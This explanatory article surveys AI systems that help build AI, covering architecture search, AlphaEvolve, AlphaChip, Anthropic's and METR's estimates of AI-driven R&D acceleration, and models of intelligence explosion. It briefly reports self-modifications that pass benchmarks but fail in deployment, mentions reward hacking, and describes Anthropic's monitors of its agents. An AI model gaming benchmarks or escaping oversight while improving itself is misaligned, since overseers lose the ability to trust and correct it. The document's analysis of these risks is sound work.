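The controller writes a layout as a list of choices. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the filters (small patterns that the layer looks for in a picture), with four options for each. That allows 64 different layers and about 10²⁷ different stacks of 15 layers, even without the extra connections that can skip layers. The search repeats four steps:

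1. The controller picks a layout, giving each choice a certain probability.
2. A training program builds the network and trains it on 45,000 pictures.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on another 5,000 pictures and cubes it to get the reward, R.
4. The program adjusts the controller's weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log P.

P is the probability that the controller gave to the layout, ∇ log P is the direction of change that would raise it, and b is a moving average of earlier results. If b is 0.729, a network with 92 per cent accuracy gets a reward of 0.92³, or 0.779, which is above b, so the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices again. A network with 85 per cent accuracy gets 0.614, which is below b, so the controller becomes less likely to repeat the choices that produced it. Cubing the accuracy gives more weight to differences among good networks, so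 going from 90 to 91 per cent adds about three times as much reward as going from 50 to 51.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU). According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, this took two weeks. A single GPU would have needed about 31 years.

The best network had an error rate of 4.47 per cent, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar human-designed one. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer themselves. This made the network five times as large and cut the error to 3.65 per cent, so its small lead over the human design depended on a human decision. A second search, for the memory cell of a network that predicts words, went better. It reduced perplexity from the previous best of 66 to 62.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between.

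The controller learned to propose better networks, but those networks did tasks other than designing networks. The controller itself used an older type of memory cell. Zoph and Le could have rebuilt it with the new cell it had designed, to see whether it then designed better networks, but they reported no such test.

### Random choices from the same menu

Zoph and Le found that their controller beat random choice. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared later methods with random search. They picked layouts at random, trained each one briefly, and kept training only the promising ones. Their best network had an error rate of 2.85 per cent on the same pictures, compared with 2.89 per cent for a leading search method called ENAS, a difference of four pictures in a test set of 10,000. On word prediction, the perplexities were 56.4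 for random search and 56.3 for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, did better than this random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent papers from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly. Most reported only the best network, apparently from a single run, so luck may explain some of the claimed advances.

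Random search did well partly because the menus had changed. Later searches usually designed one small block, which the program repeated throughout the network, and experts had filled the menu with parts they knew worked. When most combinations are good, the method of choosing among them matters less. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) adds that performance often depends on only a few settings. Suppose a network has two settings, only one of which matters, and there is time for nine trials. A three-by-three grid tries three values of the important setting, while nine random picks try nine different values.

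Random search can still match a more sophisticated method. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random search and an evolutionary method each won on three of six tasks when they searched the same set of designs. Much of the credit for a good result therefore belongs to the people who chose which designs to include in the search.

### AutoML-Zero's smaller parts

*AutoML-Zero*, a paper by Google researchers, built its candidate programs from only 65 mathematical operations, roughly those that people learn by the end of high school. It left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning. Each program has a Setup part that runs once, a Predict part that produces an answer, and a Learn part that runs after each training example. The following program, written in that style, learns to predict a number from several inputs. The memory location s0 holds the right answer, s1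 the prediction, and v0 the inputs.

| Part | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | s3 = 0.1 | Set the size of the learning step |
| Predict | s1 = v0 · v1 | Multiply each input by its weight in v1 and add the results |
| Learn | s2 = s0 − s1 | Find the error |
| Learn | s2 = s2 × s3 | Scale the error by the step size |
| Learn | v2 = s2 × v0 | Work out the change to each weight |
| Learn | v1 = v1 + v2 | Change the weights |

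This is essentially the rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960. It measures the error of the weighted sum, whereas Rosenblatt's rule for the perceptron measures the error of a yes-or-no answer. Each instruction is plain arithmetic, and the program learns only because the instructions are in the right order.

Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². The system tested up to 10,000 programs a second on each processor core, so a random search would take about three years to find one on a single core, or a little over a day on 1,000 cores. Harder tasks need longer programs, and good ones are rarer still, so the researchers used evolution instead. The system repeatedly took a random sample of programs, usually ten, copied the best one with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

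The evolved programs classified pictures better than a simple neural network with conventional training. They mostly rediscovered techniques that researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time. When training data were scarce, programs evolved that added noise to prevent the learner from memorising the examples. But the tasks were small, such as telling two kinds of picture apart at reduced size. The researchers cited the self-improving programs of Lenat and Schmidhuber as forerunners, but wrote that they had "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement", so the search did not change as the programs it produced got better at learning.

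### A training method from GPT-4

An LLM can propose designs beyond a predefined list of options, because it can write arbitrary code and draw on much of the published research. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent a formula for preference training, a late stage of making a chatbot in which the model learns from pairs of answers where people preferred one over the other.

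The standard method, DPO, minimises the loss log(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since this training began, multiplied by a constant called β. The loss falls steadily as x rises. GPT-4 received existing formulas with their scores and wrote a new one. A program used the new formula to train a model with about seven billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma, and scored the result on MT-Bench, a conversation test. GPT-4 then received that score and wrote another formula.

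After about 100 formulas, Lu and colleagues singled out one that they named DiscoPOP:

loss = (1 − σ(x/0.05)) × log(1 + e⁻ˣ) + σ(x/0.05) × e⁻ˣ

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so the formula blends DPO's loss with a simpler exponential loss in proportions that change as x rises.

| x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
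| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

DiscoPOP's loss rises between −0.1 and 0.1. Training starts at x = 0, so the loss at first pushes the model slightly towards the answer that people rejected. Few human designers would choose this. Lu and colleagues thought it might help by adding randomness, but it can also do harm. In a test where a model had to write positive film reviews, a very low β left it writing mostly negative ones, probably because training had got stuck in the dip to the left of zero.

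The gains were small. DiscoPOP scored 7.916 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.888 for DPO. On AlpacaEval, which was not used in the search, the model trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's answers 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.2 per cent for DPO, and each figure is uncertain by about one point. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO at summarising. The formula with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, which would be expected if part of its lead in the search was luck. Lu and colleagues picked DiscoPOP after seeing the results of these further tests, so its lead may also be slightly overstated.

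GPT-4 designed the formulas that improved a much smaller model. Lu and colleagues suggested that the trained models could write the next formulas themselves, which would be a form of self-improvement, but they did not try this. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, has since used a system called ShinkaEvolve to devise another loss for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their sub-networks. The loss helps to spread the work among those sub-networks. The company also reports seeing self-modifications "that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

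### ASI-Arch and its 105 designs

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that uses LLM agents to design neural networks. It proposes an architecture, writes the code, trains the network, analyses the result and uses the analysis in its next proposal. The system worked on linear attention, which takes less computation than the Transformer's method of comparing every token with all the earlier ones. A linear-attention network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each token, so doubling the length of a text only about doubles the computation.

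ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that Xu and colleagues called state of the art. The first version of their paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the Go program that beat a human champion in 2016. Critics objected to the comparison, and the current version has a plainer title. They also objected to the small scale of the search, which mostly used networks with about 20 million parameters.

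The label "state of the art" also overstates the result. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which gives the same totals for its architecture search, applies it to the 105 designs that beat DeltaNet, an existing network, in a verification phase. The researchers chose five of them for larger tests. The best beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, nearly three times the gain from Mamba2, a human-designed network, but the multiple is large mainly because Mamba2 gained only about a third of a point.

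The agents had plenty of human help. They started with about 150 notes that the researchers had extracted from 100 papers on efficient networks. The system also checked that each new network had no access to the words it was supposed to predict, because a network with that fault would get an excellent score but be useless for writing text.

*ASI-Evolve* used the same approach on training data and training algorithms. Preparing the data better raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points, about four times the gain from the best layout. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a network's layout may not be the most useful thing for AI to redesign. The LLMs that ran the research did not change in any of these experiments.

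### AI research teams and autoresearch

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes an October 2026 search that needed far fewer trials, testing 63 designs over 80 rounds. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to an existing network called GDN2. GDN2 stores information in a matrix and retrieves different parts of it for different queries. The new memory is a single list of numbers that contributes the same information to every query.

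The outputs of the two memories add up to a prediction of each token's value, and the list is updated before the matrix to reduce the error. Suppose the right value is 10, and the list contributes 4 and the matrix 2, which leaves an error of 4. If the list's update removes half of that error, the matrix's update has to correct only the remaining 2. The list can therefore store what is common to the whole context, and the matrix can store the rest.

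The researchers then trained the new network and three existing ones, including GDN2, with about 1.3 billion parameters each, and reported that the new design remained effective at that size. This is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's count of 105, because the comparison included the network that the agents were trying to improve. A model of that size is still small by the standards of 2026.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a similar project that anyone with one GPU can try. A coding agent tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. It can edit one file, which contains the network's layout and training method. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. The agent may not change the test, which is in a separate file.

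In about two days, Karpathy's agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a saving of 11 per cent. A five-minute test favours changes that help early in training, but these also worked on a larger model. The saving is more impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. But the agent ran on a much larger commercial model, and nothing it found made that model any better at research.

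### AlphaEvolve

Google's AlphaEvolve comes closer to improving itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that can improve almost any program if an automatic test can score the result. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the test. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
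2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with any background the user has provided.
3. One of two Gemini models proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. The smaller model supplies many ideas quickly, and the larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through tests of increasing difficulty, stopping early if it does badly.
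5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, from which it mostly draws the more promising programs for later rounds.

One result was a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. A computer that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs, even if most of its processor is idle. Let c be the share of a computer's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The formula gives each computer the score

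−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and favours the highest. If a job would use half of both on one computer, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. If it would use 10 per cent of the processor and 80 per cent of the memory on another, the score is about −9, because the job would leave a lot of processor capacity that nothing else could use. Google adopted the formula throughout its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

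AlphaEvolve also sped up a program that multiplies large tables of numbers during Gemini's training. The program splits each table into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing their size. This made the program 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, which implies that the program took up only about 5 per cent of the training time. No speedup of the program could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve found the rule in days. Novikov and colleagues say that engineers would have needed months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

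AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in this case speeding up Gemini's training did feed back to AlphaEvolve, but only loosely. Faster training makes a model cheaper to train, but the model gets better only if its developers put the savings to good use, such as more training. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1 per cent every three months, halving it would take about 17 years. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that the feedback takes months.

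AlphaEvolve can also improve its own prompts during a run, though the weights of the Gemini models do not change. Gemini suggests instructions for the prompts, and the system evolves these separately from the programs. In a trial on matrix multiplication, results were worse without this feature. They were also worse with only a small model, so a better Gemini would probably make AlphaEvolve a better designer.

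By 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a routine tool. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), it took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google made it generally available to cloud customers in July (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). In most cases, including Klarna's, AlphaEvolve improved the customer's system rather than itself.

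### AlphaChip and the dispute over its evidence

Google has also used AI to design its own AI chips, called TPUs. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google presented a method, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large components of a chip. A neural network places the components one at a time, and conventional software fills in the small ones around them. The network then receives a reward:

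R = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Here λ and γ set how much crowded wiring and crowded components count against a layout. The network is trained on earlier chips before it lays out a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

Other specialists doubted this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that it usually did worse than both a commercial design tool and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is an older technique that tries random moves and gradually stops accepting those that make the layout worse. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who had worked at Google, argued that the *Nature* paper gave too little information for anyone to check its claims.

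In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum. Google also said that AlphaChip had placed 25 blocks of its Trillium TPU, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter on average than in human experts' layouts.

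Google's reply is a good reason not to treat the 2023 comparison as a fair test of the full method. But it does not show that AlphaChip is better than the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot run other tools on Google's private designs. AlphaChip's use in several generations of TPUs shows that its layouts are good enough for real chips.

An AI chip placement method can get better at earning its reward without producing better chips when that reward is based on early measures such as estimated wire length. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) tested six AI methods on 20 circuits and carried each layout through the remaining design steps. Layouts that scored well on early measures often had disappointing speed, power use or area in the final design.

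AlphaEvolve works on the circuits instead of their arrangement. Its first contribution to a TPU, in 2025, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools used later in the design process also found those bits independently. The 2026 results seem more substantial. Google DeepMind now uses AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, and Dean described one of its circuits as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips. The company hasn't said how much time or power the circuit saves.

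These chips may eventually train the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on, and AlphaEvolve would then benefit from its own design work. But designing a chip often takes years, so the benefit would arrive much later than one from a change to the training software.

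## How much of AI development do AI systems do, and does it speed itself up?

AI systems write most of the code at Anthropic, and by the company's estimate they led about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Progress will keep accelerating only if better AI adds to research output faster than further improvements get harder to find, and nobody has measured either rate well.

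### How Anthropic estimated Claude's share

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means completing most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

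A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own model development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how the tasks in each category were done and how much AI took part. A separate copy of Claude then rated each category on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of the work and people only supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it reached AL5.

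The survey is broad, but Claude rated its own work. The headline figure is also sensitive to where the AL4 boundary lies. If Claude gets slightly better at many tasks that were just short of AL4, the share of work it leads can rise sharply.

Anthropic said in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by having it choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

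### Why more code need not mean faster progress

According to the same filing, the amount of code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times the 2024 level. All estimates of Anthropic's overall progress show a much smaller increase.

One reason is that coding is only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which involves deciding what to do. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

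1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding takes half of a team's time and becomes 50 times faster, the team as a whole works 1.96 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the team's speed.

Much of the extra code may also be of little use. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 per cent of their code, because AI lets people produce, with little effort, code they would not otherwise have bothered to write. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to use an earlier rise in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much faster its researchers had become. Someone pointed out in reply that if half the work had not been coding, and none of the new code were wasted, output could not even have doubled unless the other work had sped up too. A much larger rise therefore suggests wasted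 code, faster work of other kinds, or both.

Asking staff doesn't settle how much AI speeds up its own development. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Faster staff also don't speed up overall progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for computers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling overall progress would require staff to work about five times as fast. It puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight, while Anthropic's own estimate implied something like 40.

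### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR measured the models' progress instead. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

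The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

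METR guessed that AI might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for 0.18. AI's share is much less certain than the rise itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent to April 2024, about when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. A new training method can evidently produce a similar jump.

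METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The exact speedup matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*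 that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

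### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR also measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

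Models did worse on tasks where success is harder to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction needs this kind of judgement, and finding out whether the choice was good may take months. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems with automatic tests, but they have no comparable supply of research directions with known results.

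### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

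In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He was using the term broadly, for AI that helps to build its successors, which would include AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training. The two statements are compatible if improvements are getting harder to find, because Google would then need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace.

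### A roadmap with five levels

Laboratories could compare such claims more easily if they agreed on the stages of self-improvement. Thirty-five Chinese researchers proposed a scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans* in September 2026. The scale ranks AI systems from Level 1 to Level 5 by their ability to improve themselves, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* People still direct most of the development at the lower levels, but the systems take over more of it as the levels rise. The eventual aim is AI that creates its own successors with very little human input.

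The evidence from late 2026 fits the lower levels. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development but did none of it without people, and most of Google's code changes still needed a person. Agents such as ELITE, which finds and fixes limitations in its own source code, come closer to the higher levels, but they change only their scaffolds. They don't train the next model or decide what it should be.

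### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good set out the case for a runaway process in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind (quoted in Conitzer, 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*).

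The argument shows that the machine could improve on human designs, but not how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink too fast and that the time between them not grow too much.

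### A simple model of the feedback

Let S be the level of AI software, for instance the amount of useful work an AI system does with a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose that

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

The growth rate is a percentage, such as 5 per cent a month, and k is a constant that sets the initial pace. Doubling S multiplies research output by 2ᵃ, where a is the return on AI research effort. It also makes the next improvement of the same percentage 2ᵇ times as hard, where b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

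With a = 1 and b = 0.5, doubling S doubles research output but makes further progress only 1.41 times as hard. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.41, or 1.41, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With b = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. The first doubling takes 12 months in each case in the table.

| | a = 1, b = 0.5 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1.5 |
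|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 33.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Level of S after two years | 5.8 times the start | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| Level of S after three years | 68 times the start | 8 times | 5 times |

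In all three cases the AI improves itself and the improvements help with later ones, but progress accelerates only in the first. Making the software 32 times better takes under three years in the first case and over 11 years in the last. The three are still fairly close after two years, so a short record of progress is a poor guide to which case applies.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses a more detailed model of the same kind. It includes the share of potential gains, c, that survives testing, training and release to reach the next system. In the notation used here, his test is the ratio

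R = c × a / b

A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, R is 2 if all of the potential gain is realised. If only 40 per cent is realised, R falls to 0.8 and the same AI no longer speeds up its own development. Slow human review or a shortage of computers for experiments could cause such a loss.

Published estimates do not establish whether the ratio of a to b is above or below 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used values from 0.4 to 3.6. With a = 1, each doubling would take from 0.61 to 2.8 times as long as the last. Burtsev thinks existing evidence cannot separate the quantities in his formula, and he chose values to illustrate different outcomes.

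A group of laboratories can also have a ratio above 1 even if no single laboratory does. Suppose an advance at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further advance at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. If each starts with one advance, each has 1.1 in the next round, 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. Without the exchange, each would have only 0.7.

### Development time, computing power and chips

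Taken literally, the accelerating case in the table reaches an infinite level after 41 months, so something must limit it. One limit is the time it takes to build each new system. Burtsev shows that a gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however much research is going on. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can at best double every six months. The fourth and fifth doublings in the table each take less than six months, which is too short for the improved AI to contribute to them as the simple model assumes.

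Experiments take up much of each development cycle. A model that generates a hundred ideas in an afternoon still has to test them, and the tests need computing power. Researchers can save some computing power by running small tests first. In five-minute training runs, Karpathy's autoresearch agent found improvements that also worked on a larger model. But some effects appear only in large models, and training one can take months.

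Better software is only one source of progress. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, report that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress alone, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year and effective computing power 34-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that growth is only about 45 per cent faster, because the other two sources would still grow at the same pace.

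Factories, data centres and power stations also take years to build. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and the supply grows at a rate of 25 per cent a year. If human-level AI arrives when the supply is already twice what it needs, enough computing power for superintelligence takes another 15.6 years to build up, although the software would be ready in 11.8 years. That growth rate is very low by recent standards. Genewein and colleagues put the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes only 3.3 years. Chip making can delay an acceleration considerably, but the length of the delay depends on how much investors will pay for and how fast builders can work.

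There may also be only so much to discover with one approach to AI. Burtsev lets b rise steadily as a technology approaches its limit, so even strong feedback eventually weakens. The table shows how many years it takes to reach human-level AI and superintelligence in his main scenarios. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years, a figure he based on expert surveys.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest value of R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
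|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.45 |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the dates, which are not forecasts. The starting point of 24 years is slow for a field whose developers talk about the next few years. Even weak feedback, with R far below 1, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Strong feedback shortens the gap between the two stages much more than it shortens the wait for human-level AI. In every row, the process slows again near the limit unless a new architecture or training method moves the limit further away.

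### Whether the acceleration will continue

People who expect an explosion can point out that acceleration has already begun. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that research there could be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

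A modest speed-up today can be followed by a very large one soon, because most of the benefit of automation comes when AI takes over the last tasks. If AI makes half the work 50 times as fast, the whole job goes 1.96 times as fast. With 90 per cent of the work automated, it goes 8.5 times as fast, and with 99 per cent, 34 times.

Sceptics doubt that AI will automate the last tasks as easily, because those need judgement or large experiments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. John Thickstun of Cornell University told the Associated Press that developers have for years used models to write code for the next generation, and that earlier attempts to have AI train better AI brought only minor improvements. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI's growing role in research does not by itself show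 sustained recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, note that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve and levels off.

Thickstun's point about creative leaps is somewhat less convincing in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. However, proofs are unusually easy to check compared with new ways of training AI.

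A doubling of Anthropic's pace fits the start of an explosion, but it also fits a single large boost to everyone from AI taking over the coding, with the rest of the work unchanged. The next few models should help distinguish the two. If an explosion is starting, the pace should rise again without a matching rise in computing power or staff. If the boost happened only once, the pace should settle at its new level. Measuring this will require scores that reflect real ability rather than reward hacking, and more openness about the resources that went into each model.

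### How developers are responding

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but says rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue".

Anthropic has argued that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as The Decoder reported, provided that others can verify the pause. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company promised to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have. It also published figures on how it supervises its agents, which do so much work that it relies on AI for most of the supervision. An automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000 in August.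 A second monitor checks actions afterward and flags about 100,000 records a week, of which people review about 50.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

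Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delays when a better model can help build the next one, adding about 8 per cent to a six-month development cycle. In Burtsev's model, a longer cycle makes gains amplify more slowly but does not change whether they amplify.

### Whether to start when a rival might

A company that holds back from recursive self-improvement may worry that a competitor will go ahead. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, analysed this choice in November 2026. In his model, two players each decide whether to start the process. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1, but each process does expected damage r to both players. The best choice depends on r and on whether a second process adds to the danger.

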